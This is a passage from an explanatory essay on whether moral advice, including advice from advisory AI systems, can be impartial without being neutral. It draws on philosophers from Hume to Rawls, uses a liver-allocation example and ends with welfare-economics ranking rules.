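# Can moral advice be impartial when every ranking of outcomes depends on values? The arguments, and how advisory AI is tested for bias

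## What impartial, neutral and biased mean, and where an advisory system makes value choices

Moral advice is a recommendation about what someone ought to do. People usually expect it to be impartial, meaning that the adviser should not favour a friend or a paying client. But a recommendation also requires ranking the possible outcomes from better to worse, even if some pairs are left unranked. Facts help to build that ranking but are not enough to complete it. For example, a doctor can establish that one treatment offers a longer life and another a less painful one, but she cannot determine by measurement which matters more.

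Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether moral advice can be impartial. The question also became a practical problem when hospitals, courts and public agencies adopted advisory AI, systems that give a score, ranking or recommendation to the person or body making the decision. These include both statistical formulas with a couple of dozen inputs and language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers and auditors test such systems for bias, but the value of a finding of no bias depends on how the tester defined "bias".

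### Impartial without being neutral

An adviser is *impartial* if she gives no person's interests more or less weight merely because of who that person is. She is *neutral* if she meets the stronger demand of relying on no view about which outcomes are better. Advice is *value-laden* if it rests on at least one value choice, a decision that facts alone do not settle. Value-laden advice can still be impartial, but it cannot be neutral.

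The philosopher Bernard Gert gave the standard analysis of the broader, formal idea. In *Impartiality*, Gert (2005) says that a person is impartial towards a group in a certain respect if and only if it makes no difference to her actions, in that respect, which members of the group gain or lose by them. Calling someone impartial therefore means little without saying towards whom and in what respect. A teacher may grade exams impartially and still call on the boys more often than the girls. An impartial person can also be inconsistent. Gert imagines a sulking baseball umpire who changes his strike zone every three innings without caring which team it hurts, which makes him a bad umpire but still an impartial one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) adds a case in which it is wrong to be impartial. A parent who has promised an heirloom to one of two sons breaks that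 promise by tossing a coin to decide who gets it, even though the toss favours neither son.

The clearest example of someone who is impartial but not neutral also comes from baseball. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone. A larger zone helps pitchers, and a smaller one helps batters. Gert describes two consistent umpires who don't care which team wins. One likes high-scoring games and the other likes low-scoring ones, so they call some close pitches differently, while staying within the accepted reading of the rules. Both are impartial between the teams but not between pitchers and batters.

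Using a machine to judge does not remove the need for value choices. In 2026 Major League Baseball began to let players appeal an umpire's ball or strike call to an automated system, which needs an exact strike zone. As CBS Sports' *How does MLB's ball-strike challenge system work?* explains, the league had tried a three-dimensional zone over the whole plate and a flat one at its front edge, but gave up both because they produced too many strikes. It settled on a flat rectangle over the middle of the plate, which came closest to the game people knew. The rectangle is the same for every team, but the league chose it partly for the kind of game it produces, so nobody could have found it just by measuring pitches more carefully.

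UN Peacekeeping's *Principles of peacekeeping* makes the same distinction: peacekeepers should be impartial between the parties to a conflict but not neutral in carrying out their mandate. It compares them to a good referee, who penalizes fouls. A referee who called no fouls on either side because they considered fouls a matter of opinion would be neutral but would not be doing the job.

Judges are a harder case, because people sometimes expect them to have no views. Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Republican Party of Minnesota v. White* reprints the main opinions from a 2002 case about a Minnesota rule that stopped judicial candidates from announcing their views on disputed legal questions. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court majority, took the root meaning of judicial impartiality to be a lack of bias for or against either party. A judge with firm legal opinions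 can meet that standard, because although a party that argues against her opinion will probably lose, so would anyone else who made the same argument. Scalia thought it "virtually impossible" to find a judge with no preconceptions about the law, and saw no good reason to look for one. He allowed that open-mindedness, a willingness to reconsider those preconceptions, may be desirable in a judge.

The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four. In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens accused the majority of missing why impartiality matters in a judge. Gert uses split votes like this one to argue that impartiality doesn't guarantee agreement. If it did, every split decision among well-informed justices would prove that at least one of them was partial. He argues that rational, fully impartial people can rank death, pain and disability differently, and so can disagree about what to do.

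### One liver, two patients

The point matters more when the adviser recommends who lives. Suppose one liver is available and two patients could use it. Patient Y is 30 and would live 3 years without the transplant and 40 with it. Patient O is 65 and would live half a year without it and 12 years with it. Everyone accepts these figures. Here are four rules a hospital might follow.

| Rule | Patient Y, aged 30 | Patient O, aged 65 | Who gets the liver |
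|---|---|---|---|
| Sickest first (years left without a transplant) | 3 | 0.5 | O |
| Most years gained within five years | 2 | 4.5 | O |
| Most years gained over a lifetime | 37 | 11.5 | Y |
| Priority to those who have lived least (years lived so far) | 30 | 65 | Y |

The second row counts only the first five years. Y would live three of those years anyway and so gains two, while O would live half a year anyway and so gains four and a half.

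All four rules are impartial in the sense that they use only the stated facts about each patient, not the patient's identity. If the names on the two files were swapped, each rule would still assign the liver to the same file. Yet two rules favor one patient and two favor the other, because they are based on different views of what matters: urgency, added years of life, or having lived fewer years so far.

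One could object that age is part of who a person is, so a rule that uses age (or remaining years, which track age closely) is not impartial. People who work on real transplant rules disagree about this. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote a patient group's 2015 comments on the planned Transplant Benefit Score, which since 2018 has ordered adult patients in the UK for most livers from donors after brain death. The group wanted youth to count for more, arguing that a death at a younger age loses more years and that young patients have not yet had their chance at a career or a family. Narayanan and colleagues also list the opposite remedy, removing age as a factor. They dislike that option, though they think it may be easier to defend to non-experts.

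The definition of impartiality does not settle which of them is right. It rules out giving a person less weight *merely* because of who she is, but the disagreement is over whether "she is 65" is merely a fact about her identity or a reason to give her less weight. Gert similarly argues that there is no impartial way to choose the group to which impartiality applies. One has to choose the group, and decide which facts count as reasons, on other grounds.

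### Three senses of bias

In *Bias*, Oswald and Paul review how criminology, computer science and law define the word "bias", and say it probably comes from the Old French *biais*, a slant. Some writers use it as a description and others as an accusation. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) blame this double use for much of the confusion over biased algorithms, and return to an older, neutral meaning, in which bias is deviation from a standard. That definition helps, provided the writer specifies the standard.

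*Statistical bias* is systematic error, a tendency to miss in one direction. If a model predicts that patients like O will live a year without a transplant, and such patients live half a year on average, the model is statistically biased. Errors that scatter evenly around the true value are not statistical bias, however large they are. Researchers can detect this kind of bias from follow-up records without judging what is good or fair.

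Most people who call a system biased against women or a racial group mean that there is an *unjustified difference in treatment*. Data can reveal the difference, but whether it is unjustified depends on which facts about people are good reasons to treat them differently. Requiring identical treatment does not solve the problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, jailing every accused person for a year, guilty or innocent, would be equal treatment but would not treat them as equals. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* criticizes much of the literature on algorithms on this point. It argues that calling an algorithm biased in policy and activism also imposes a particular moral conception of bias on others, along with demands that they repair the system or compensate its victims.

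A *slant towards some values* is a tendency to favour some kinds of outcome over others. The five-year rule favours people in urgent need, and the lifetime rule favours people who could live for many more years. Any system that makes recommendations has a slant in this sense, so a critic would have to argue that the slant is a bad one or that the wrong people chose it.

A system can have one of these faults without the others. If the five-year rule had perfect predictions and were applied to every patient in the same way, it would have no statistical bias and no inconsistency between patients, but its slant would still put O ahead of Y. One fault can also cause another. If a model overstates how long women survive without a transplant, a hospital that uses it to treat the sickest first will leave women waiting longer than equally sick men. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, argues that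 morally important bias can result from statistical bias.

### From target variable to human decision

An advisory system reaches its recommendation through a series of steps, and value choices come in at most of them.

| Step | In the liver case | Can facts settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Target variable | Years of survival, or years in good health | No |
| Time horizon | Five years, or a lifetime | No, though the available data limit the options |
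| Prediction | Y would live 3 years without the liver and 40 with it | Mostly |
| Weighting of errors and benefits | Whether a year counts for more when it goes to the sicker patient | No |
| Threshold | How likely a patient must be to benefit before joining the waiting list | No |
| Recommendation | "Offer the liver to O" | It follows from the steps above, but its form is a choice |
| Human decision | A surgeon or committee accepts the advice or overrides it | No |

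The *target variable* is the measurable quantity that developers build a system to predict. Survival is an attractive target because developers can count it. Some health systems instead count quality-adjusted life years, which account for pain and the ability to manage daily tasks, but this also gives disabled patients lower priority. Narayanan and colleagues think that people who check algorithms for unfairness pay too much attention to the inputs and too little to the target.

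The choice of *time horizon* is not neutral, though it can look like a technicality. The developers of the UK score understandably used five years, because they had no data for longer follow-up. For Y and O, any horizon between six months and fourteen and a half years gives the liver to O, and any longer horizon gives it to Y. The result switches at fourteen and a half years because Y's countable gain then overtakes O's, which stopped growing at year twelve, and not because anything happens to either patient at that point.

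*Prediction* depends mostly on facts. If patients who were predicted to live three years lived about three years, the model is predicting well. But nobody can observe how long the same patient lives both with and without the transplant. At least one of the two figures is always an inference from other people, and somebody has to judge which people are similar enough.

Predictions are sometimes wrong, and the *weighting* step concerns how much each kind of mistake matters. For example, a simpler system might flag patients it predicts will die within three months without a liver transplant. A "positive" means only that the system flagged the patient.

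| | Would die within three months | Would survive three months |
|---|---|---|
| **System flags the patient** | True positive | False positive: a liver goes early to someone who could have waited |
| **System does not flag the patient** | False negative: someone who could not wait is left waiting | True negative |

The false positive rate is the share of patients in the right-hand column whom the system flags. If 100 patients would survive and the system flags 20 of them, the rate is 20 per cent. The false negative rate is the share of patients in the left-hand column whom the system does not flag.

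The *threshold* is the score above which the system recommends action. If the hospital lowers it, the system misses fewer dying patients but raises more false alarms. Better predictions can reduce both kinds of error, but as long as some error remains, someone has to decide how many of one kind to accept in order to avoid the other.

Courts have long faced this choice. In *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a 12-year-old boy whom a New York judge had found responsible for stealing $112 from a pocketbook. The judge conceded that the proof might not establish guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but state law required only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that guilt was more likely than not. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling.

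Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurring opinion explains that a court can only form a belief about what probably happened, so it will sometimes convict the innocent (a false positive) and sometimes acquit the guilty (a false negative). The standard of proof governs how often each mistake occurs. In a private suit over money, the two mistakes are about equally bad, so a preponderance of the evidence is enough. The criminal standard, Harlan wrote, rests on "a fundamental value determination of our society" that convicting an innocent person is far worse than letting a guilty one go. The New York judge could have applied either standard impartially, but the boy's fate would have depended on which one he used, even with the same evidence and the same belief about it.

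The *recommendation* can be a single name, a ranked list or a set of scores with their uncertainties, and each leaves the reader a different amount of discretion. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose giving the user much more control. Their software is modelled on the ideal observer, an imagined judge who is fully informed, disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, except that it would take its moral criteria from the user. It would, for example, recommend restaurants that suit a user's concern for animal welfare. This works well enough for restaurants, but if patients Y and O both need the only available liver, they may well supply different criteria, and somebody must still choose whose to use.

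The last step is the *human decision*. A surgeon may have information the system lacks, such as that a patient no longer wants the operation. She may also rank the outcomes differently. For example, she may override a five-year score and offer the liver to Y because she also values the years after the fifth, even if she has found no mistake in the score.

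## The philosophical argument: why a dispassionate judge still has to take sides between outcomes

A surgeon who overrides a score and a committee that follows it may know the same facts and have no friends on the waiting list. Philosophers have long tried to explain how two such judges can still disagree. Much of what they say fits into a short argument:

1. Anyone who advises choosing one option over another ranks the first above the second.
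2. To have a reason for that ranking, she needs a standard of better and worse, which settles which differences between the options count and how much.
3. Knowing the facts and having no favourites do not, even together, supply that standard.
4. So every adviser relies on some further commitment about values.

"Facts" here means non-moral facts, such as how long a patient will live. Some philosophers resist the argument by holding that there are moral facts as well.

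Step 1 is nearly true by definition, though advice also comes in weaker forms. A doctor may say that two treatments are equally good, or that she cannot compare them. If one treatment then becomes slightly cheaper, a doctor who judged them exactly equal should now prefer it, but one who could not compare them probably still can't. Calling the treatments equally good is therefore a fairly precise judgment about value. An adviser who says only that she cannot compare them escapes the argument because she has not given advice.

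Step 2 seems to hold even though good advisers often work by intuition. A nurse with thirty years on a ward may know which patient to see first without being able to state a rule. If her choices follow a pattern, the pattern shows what she counts as important, and if they follow none, it is hard to see why anyone should listen to her. The standard also need not be controversial. If two painkillers work equally well but one causes nausea, a doctor recommends the other because she assumes that nausea is bad, and nobody will object. Much everyday advice rests on assumptions as widely shared as this one, which may be why people rarely notice them.

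Most of the dispute is about step 3. If the facts and a lack of favouritism settled every ranking, any two rules that used the same facts and ignored who the people were would give the same advice. But the rules for allocating a single liver give different advice. Treating the sickest first gives it to O, who is 65, while maximizing years of life gives it to Y, who is 30. Someone could still reply that one of these rules must involve an error of reasoning, even though it gets no fact wrong and favours nobody.

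### Hume on what reason can prefer

The Scottish philosopher David Hume denied that reasoning could settle such a question. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that people use reason only to work out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, and to discover matters of fact, including what causes what. Neither use produces a preference. He also argued that a desire cannot be false or contradict reason, because, unlike a belief, it does not represent the world as being a certain way. Hume allowed that a desire can loosely be called unreasonable when a person fears something that does not exist, or chooses a means that will not achieve her end. Otherwise he accepted that no preference is contrary to reason, even preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He was not recommending that preference, but he thought that whatever is wrong with it is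 not a mistake in reasoning.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argued that we cannot rank outcomes by reason alone. Reason can show that an action is useful for some end, but if we did not care about the end, we would not care about the means either. He thought we prefer helpful results to harmful ones because of a feeling of humanity. On this view, a perfect predictor without that feeling could forecast exactly what would follow from each of a hospital's choices, but would have no basis for recommending one.

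Followers of Immanuel Kant reject Hume's account because they hold that practical reason rules out some aims, such as using another person merely as a tool. Step 3 depends only on the weaker claim that reason leaves some rankings open. A Kantian could show that it is irrational to sell the liver to whichever patient's family offers the largest bribe, and still find no contradiction in either treating the sickest first or saving the most years of life.

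### Smith's spectator and Firth's observer

If feeling has to supply the preference, the preference may be biased. Hume's friend Adam Smith dealt with this in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) by asking how an impartial spectator would feel. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, reconstructs how Smith thought people come to imagine such a spectator. We approve of someone's reaction when we picture ourselves in his situation and find that we would react the same way. Other people judge us the same way, and we learn to see ourselves as they see us. Then we notice that the actual onlookers are sometimes ignorant of the facts or have something to gain. Because we want to deserve praise as well as receive it, we imagine an onlooker without these faults, who has no particular connection with anyone involved. From that position a person can see himself as one of many,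 with no better claim than anybody else.

Smith's spectator is impartial but has plenty of feelings, and Smith knew that such feelings vary from place to place. He remarked that manners admired in Russia would seem barbarous at the French court, and that thrift normal in Amsterdam would look miserly in a Polish nobleman. Ben-Moshe suggests that people first form a spectator who applies their own society's standards fairly, and later, by learning about outsiders and imagining their lives, form a universal one who can judge those standards. His example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist and insisted that defenders of the trade were misinformed about Africans. The universal spectator forbids slavery and genocide because they disregard some people's interests, but otherwise leaves many judgments to local standards. He would presumably condemn a hospital that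 ignored old patients altogether, but it is less clear that he would choose between Y and O, since each rule considers both patients' interests.

In his 1952 paper *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means that any ideal observer, a judge without local attachments, would react to it in a certain way. He gave this observer six features and admitted that any plausible account of such a being would be "a partial description of God".

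| Feature | What it means | What it contributes in the liver case |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient about non-ethical facts | Knows everything except what is right or wrong | The correct survival figures for Y and O |
| Omnipercipient | Can vividly imagine all those facts at once | A full grasp of what each death would be like |
| Disinterested | Has no interest in any particular person or thing | No favour for a relative or a donor to the hospital |
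| Dispassionate | Has no emotions that could sway the judgment | No extra weight for the patient who cries |
| Consistent | Reacts in the same way to the same case | The same answer tomorrow as today |
| Normal in other respects | Is otherwise like an average human being | Any preference that remains |

The first five features make the observer a better judge but do not determine which patient to favor. A preference for Y or O would have to come from the sixth, the observer's ordinary human nature, and ordinary people disagree about this kind of case.

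Firth considered giving his ideal observer love and compassion but left them out. *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell 2018) quotes his reason, which was that these virtues help a judge only through the knowledge and disinterestedness that come with them. Critics thought the resulting judge would not care what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Impartiality* explains that a judge with no interests or emotions seems indifferent, and that stipulating that she is also wise does not help unless we already know what a wise person would choose. The stipulation also threatens to make the theory circular, because it would define right judgments as those of an observer who always judges rightly.

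Campbell instead gives the observer benevolence, which he defines as impartial care for the welfare of conscious creatures. The observer's preferences come from this benevolence, and they lead Campbell to a form of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most welfare. He accepts what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of people with excellent lives. A reader who rejects that result may reasonably trace the disagreement to Campbell's definition of benevolence.

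### Whether two ideal observers could disagree

Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, admired much of Firth's theory. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall, 2006) reprints Brandt's list of its merits, one of which is that it explains why people facing a moral decision value advice from someone knowledgeable, impartial and consistent. But Brandt doubted that every ideal observer would react the same way. People's attitudes come partly from their upbringing, and more information will not necessarily change them.

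Brandt had some evidence from fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona. Hopi children sometimes played with captured birds so roughly that the birds died, and the adults he asked saw little wrong with it. He looked for a factual belief that would explain why his own reaction differed, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, but did not find one. Critics have replied that it is very hard to show that two communities understand an act in the same way, so his example is suggestive at best.

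If Brandt is right, one ideal observer might approve of giving the liver to Y while another disapproves. Firth's definition then has the awkward result that the choice is neither right nor wrong, because not every ideal observer would approve and not every one would disapprove. Brandt therefore suggested a relativist version of the theory, which gives up the claim that one answer holds for everybody.

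Philosophers still dispute whether ideal observers could disagree. Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, notes that Thomas Carson has developed a version of the theory that allows them to, while Taliaferro argued in 1988 that there is no reason to expect them to. In an intermediate form of Carson's position, all the observers agree on some moral questions but not on others. That seems the most plausible view of transplant decisions. It is hard to imagine an ideal observer giving a liver to a patient it could not help when another patient would live for decades with it, but two ideal observers might well differ over Y and O.

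Even if ideal observers always agreed, an adviser would need to know what they agreed on. Kawall thinks this is less of a problem than it looks, because a decent and well-informed person can predict an ideal observer's reactions without being omniscient, just as we can predict how a bat will react without being able to echolocate. His example is torture, which we can be confident the observer would oppose. But torture is an easy case because every plausible candidate for an ideal observer would oppose it. When the candidates disagree, an adviser has to choose one before she can predict the verdict, and that choice involves the same values she hoped the observer would supply.

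### Whether "the best outcome" makes sense

The argument so far depends on the assumption that one outcome can be better than another, and not only better for someone. Consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their results, rely on this assumption. As *Impartiality* explains, they think we can speak of the best consequences without asking "best for whom?"

In a famous example from 1793, William Godwin imagined a fire that threatens Archbishop Fénelon and a chambermaid, only one of whom can be rescued. Godwin chose the archbishop because his books would benefit thousands, and he said the choice should be the same if the chambermaid were the rescuer's own mother. His reasoning was impartial in that a chambermaid who was about to write the same books would have had an equal claim. The example shows how far impartiality can go when combined with a confident ranking of outcomes. Many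 readers think Godwin's ranking, or his use of it, was monstrous.

Four philosophers in the second half of the twentieth century questioned whether any such ranking exists. In his 1956 paper *Good and Evil*, Peter Geach pointed out that a red car is red and is a car, but a small elephant is small only for an elephant. He argued that "good" works like "small", so there are good knives and good doctors, but nothing is just good. "Event" is too general a word to supply a standard. Caesar's murder was bad for Caesar as a living organism, and it was a good or bad act by his killers, but Geach thought it made no sense to ask whether it was a good or bad event.

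Judith Jarvis Thomson developed a similar view in *Goodness and Advice*, lectures published in 2001. She argued that whatever is good is good in some way: good for a person, good at a task, good to eat. An instruction to bring about the best outcome is therefore incomplete until someone specifies "best in what way". If she is right, an adviser has to consider the particular ways in which each option would be good or bad for people, and what the adviser owes them, and cannot just calculate which option produces the most good and recommend it.

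Philippa Foot was more willing to accept talk of good states of affairs. In *Utilitarianism and the Virtues*, published in the 1980s, she asked why utilitarianism remains compelling even to people who dislike its conclusions, and answered that it seems absurd to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one. But she thought that phrases like "a better state of affairs" get their moral sense from benevolence, which gives us reason to want other people to do well. Benevolence is only one virtue, and justice limits what we may do out of benevolence. So we cannot rank all states of affairs from outside morality and then use the ranking to show that justice is irrational.

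In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek imagined someone who owns a dose of a drug. One man, David, needs all of it to survive, while five other people need only a fifth each. Taurek said he would toss a coin, giving each of the six an even chance. The coin toss leads to three deaths on average, whereas always saving the five leads to one. Taurek denied that this made the coin toss worse, because each person would lose only his own life and nobody would suffer the loss of five. David's death would be worse for David, the other deaths would be worse for the five, and Taurek saw no further standpoint from which either outcome was simply worse.

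Consequentialists have replied to each part of this challenge. They can tell Geach and Thomson that ordinary people understand what it means to say it would have been better if the earthquake had killed fewer people. They can also define the better outcome as the one an impartial and benevolent person would have most reason to prefer, although this brings back the question of which impartial person. Parfit's work on future generations gives them a stronger reply. Suppose a wasteful energy policy changes who meets whom, and so which children people have. A century later, people live worse lives than others would have lived under a careful policy, but they would never have existed without the wasteful one. Most people think the wasteful policy's outcome is worse, even though it may be worse for nobody. If they are right, critics can't always object to such a judgment by asking "worse for whom?"

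Samuel Scheffler answered Foot in 1985. He argued that even without a complete ranking of states of affairs, it is puzzling for a rule against killing to forbid one killing that would prevent several others, because the rule treats killings as seriously objectionable yet results in more of them.

Frances Kamm argues against Taurek using very little arithmetic. Suppose A is in danger on one island and B and C are in danger on another.

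1. A's death and B's death would be equally bad.
2. It would be worse for B and C both to die than for B alone to die.
3. So it would be worse for B and C to die than for A to die.

The first premise expresses impartiality, and the second is only that an additional death makes things worse. Economists such as John Harsanyi have derived formal results from similar conditions. Taurek's best answer is to reject the first premise. He can say that we have no more reason to save A than B without saying that the two deaths are equally bad, just as a doctor may have no preference between two treatments without thinking them equal. If the deaths are not exactly equal, adding C does not have to make one outcome worse than the other. This answer is consistent but hard to accept, since someone who held to it would still toss a coin if there were a thousand people on the second island.

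None of this makes neutral advice possible. Taurek's coin toss rests on the conviction that giving each person an equal chance matters more than the number of survivors, which is as much a value commitment as preferring to save more people. If Geach and Thomson are right, step 2 still holds, but the standard no longer has to be an impersonal ranking of outcomes. The adviser must then also decide for whom, or in what way, the recommended option is better.

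### Four ways out

One reply to the argument is that some ranking is correct. *Realism, Moral* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) defines moral realists as people who believe that moral judgments are claims of fact and that some of them are true. Suppose bias means deviation from a standard, and the standard is the moral truth. If saving more years of life does in fact matter more than urgency, an adviser who says so is no more biased than a doctor who reports a blood type correctly.

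Widespread disagreement does not refute moral realism. Enoch's *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism* reviews the arguments from disagreement and tentatively concludes that disagreement threatens realism much less than philosophers tend to think. But an adviser still faces a practical difficulty, because two hospitals with opposite rules can both be run by sincere realists, and realism gives neither of them a test that would persuade the other. A public body may also need more than the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* summarizes the "public reason" view, which holds that a government may use coercive power only if it can justify that use by principles that all citizens could reasonably accept. Realism may show that an adviser's ranking is justified, but she still relies on a view about which outcomes are better, so she is not neutral.

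An adviser might instead avoid ranking outcomes and tell people only what their duties are, such as keeping promises, not killing, and asking for consent before operating. This sometimes works. A parent who promised an heirloom to one son should give it to him, without having to calculate which son would enjoy it more. This kind of advice fits well with a tradition going back to Kant, described in Cottingham's *Impartiality*, that bases impartiality on fairness and equal respect for persons.

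But duties are value commitments too. An adviser who tells a doctor never to kill one patient to save five has taken a position that Godwin would have rejected. Duties also conflict, as when keeping a promise to one patient means abandoning another, and then someone has to weigh them. Many other choices can't be settled by duties at all. Giving the liver to Y breaks no promise to O and does not kill him in the sense the rule forbids, and the same is true of Y if O gets the liver. If the only duty that applies is to save a life when one can, the hospital may give the liver to either patient.

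A third response, from Giubilini and Savulescu, is to let users supply the values. Their artificial moral advisor keeps some of Firth's six features and changes others. It is dispassionate and consistent, giving the same advice whenever the criteria and facts are the same. It cannot be omniscient, so it uses the user's moral views to decide which facts are relevant. It is not a normal human being, though its user is. Its advice is conditional, taking the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this."

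Many people could not state their principles, so the software would derive rules from their answers to questions. It might also show several options, ranked by how well each fits those rules. A Catholic who did not know what her church required could choose a version set up by Catholic experts. The software is not meant to flatter users. Someone who asked for strict utilitarian advice might hear that he should give away half his income, and might then decide to give a third, or to stop being a utilitarian.

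The obvious objection is that the software would serve a psychopath as well as a saint. Giubilini and Savulescu accept this and propose "moral filters", perhaps chosen by a panel of experts, which would stop the advisor from recommending killing or theft. They admit that the advisor would then be unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified. They think societies can defend such limits on practical grounds, without settling whether morality is relative, since every society already imposes basic rules on people who disagree with them. That is a reasonable defence of the filters, but it doesn't make them neutral, because the user's values operate only within limits set by the experts' values.

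A further problem arises when the advice affects other people. Giubilini and Savulescu say that the advisor would be disinterested unless its user instructed it otherwise. A surgeon could therefore tell it to give extra weight to her own relatives, and it would do so unless a filter stopped her. Because the software takes fewer sides about values, it would favor some people over others at a user's request. This hardly matters when the user is choosing a restaurant, but when a surgeon is allocating a liver, it gives up the kind of impartiality that patients have most reason to want.

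The last way to avoid taking sides is to recommend nothing. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) examines several ways a language model could do this when answering political questions. It can refuse to answer, which is clear and avoids a slanted reply, but may leave a member of a minority group without information about her rights. It can reply with a related fact. Asked what share of a budget should go to schools, it might say that the current share is 30 per cent, and some users will take that as an endorsement of 30 per cent. Or it can present all the reasonable views, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and a weak position may look stronger when it appears beside a good one.

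Fisher and colleagues also repeat the common argument that doing nothing implicitly favours the stronger side, which is often true but not always. If an adviser refuses to choose between Y and O, the hospital might follow its old list, toss a coin or lose the liver while people argue, and none of these necessarily favours the stronger side. Refusing does avoid the four-step argument, because someone who recommends nothing has not ranked anything. Listing the options avoids it only in part, because the adviser still decides which options to include and which of their effects to mention, although a long and fair list leaves the user much freer than a single name does.

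### Procedure, aim and effect

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ways of life. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. A procedure is neutral if one can justify it without appealing to any moral values, or by appealing only to minimal ones such as consistency. A policy has a neutral aim if it is not designed to promote one "comprehensive doctrine" (a person's overall view of life and of right and wrong) over another. It has a neutral effect if it does not help one doctrine gain followers at another's expense.

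Rawls claimed only neutrality of aim for his own theory of justice. He thought that its principles had moral content, so it was not neutral in procedure, and that any constitution inevitably influences which ways of life flourish, so his theory could not be neutral in effect.

Rawls's distinction helps specify which kinds of neutrality are impossible in advice. Advice that people follow cannot be neutral in its effects. If a hospital gives livers to the patients who would gain the most years, the young tend to benefit, while treating the sickest first helps a different group. Advice also cannot be fully neutral in its procedure, because consistency alone does not choose between those rules. A hospital can apply either rule evenly to everyone, but this does not justify choosing that rule, since the other could be applied just as evenly.

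Neutrality of aim is possible between persons and between religions, but not between outcomes. A committee can choose a transplant rule without trying to favor Catholics over atheists or one surgeon's patients over another's. But to choose the rule that saves the most years of life, it must aim at saving years of life. It is also hard to check whether a committee's aim is neutral because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intentions.

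In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz considered two meanings of neutrality in a conflict, helping neither side and helping both equally, which can require different actions. Suppose a country has always sold grain to one of two neighbours that are now at war. Continuing to sell helps that neighbour, and stopping harms it. Which choice counts as neutral depends on whether the baseline is the existing trade or no trade. Raz did not think governments should make neutrality their ideal, but he wrote that it "can be a matter of degree". Fisher and colleagues build on that remark to argue that developers can bring a model closer to neutrality but never make it fully neutral. Similarly, a transplant adviser that shows the result under several rules, and identifies the rule it used, is less one-sided than one that prints a single name.

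### What follows from the argument

If the argument is sound, no recommendation is neutral. Advice can still be impartial, because preferring a kind of outcome is not the same as favouring a person. An adviser who prefers outcomes with more years of life would give the liver to O if O had more years to gain than Y, even if Y were her nephew.

Rankings that depend on values need not be arbitrary. Hume thought preferences begin in feeling, but he also thought some feelings were better informed than others, and the tests that Smith and Firth proposed can rule out many rankings. A ranking may depend on a false belief about how much a patient suffers, conflict with what its defender says about a similar case, or be one she would drop if she imagined herself in the patient's place. People do revise their rankings for reasons like these, but the tests probably cannot reduce the possible rankings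 to one.

Advice that depends on values can still be justified. People who deny this assume that a justification must start from no values at all. Nobody can meet that standard, including them, since "advisers should be neutral" is itself a value judgment. A hospital that gives livers to the most urgent patients first can explain that some patients will die within weeks while others can wait for another liver. Someone who cares more about total years of life may still disagree, but she can examine that reason and respond to it.

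## What impartiality alone can settle: results from welfare economics

Welfare economists compare outcomes by how well off people are in them. To measure how far impartiality narrows the choice, they write each outcome as a list of numbers, one per person, and ask which lists every impartial judge would have to prefer. Here are four outcomes for three people, with higher numbers for better lives.

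| Outcome | Pia | Quentin | Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 25 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 7 | 1 | 6 |

Suppose for now that we can compare these numbers between people, so that Rosa really is better off than Quentin in B. Some economists doubt that anyone can make such comparisons, but several of the results below depend on them.

### Anonymity, Pareto and the Suppes–Sen rule

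Economists express impartiality as *anonymity*, the condition that two outcomes are equally good if they contain the same numbers and differ only in who gets which. So D, which is (7, 1, 6), is exactly as good as (1, 6, 7). Anonymity alone ranks very few outcomes, because most pairs do not contain the same numbers. Economists therefore add the *Pareto principle*, which holds that one outcome is better than another if nobody is worse off in it and somebody is better off. This is still a value commitment, though a mild one, because someone who cared about equality above everything would prefer (5, 5, 5) to (5, 5, 9).

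The Pareto principle ranks D below B and C, since all three people do at least as well in those outcomes. It cannot rank D below A, because Pia has 7 in D and only 1 in A, but adding anonymity makes this possible. If we rearrange D so that Pia gets 1, Quentin 6 and Rosa 7, the new outcome is as good as D by anonymity. It is worse than A by Pareto, because Pia does equally well in both and the other two do worse in the new outcome. So D is worse than A.

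The general procedure is to sort the people in each outcome from worst-off to best-off and compare the outcomes position by position. One outcome is better than another if people are at least as well off in every position and better off in at least one. Economists call this the Suppes–Sen rule, after the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who wrote *Some formal models of grading principles* (1966), and the economist Amartya Sen. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, recalls Sen's example of a devout Muslim and a devout Hindu who are given pork or beef. To compare their positions, an observer has to decide whether to imagine eating each meal with his own tastes or with those of the person eating it.

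The rule does not rank A, B and C against one another, because in any pair one is higher in the worst-off position and the other is higher in the best-off position.

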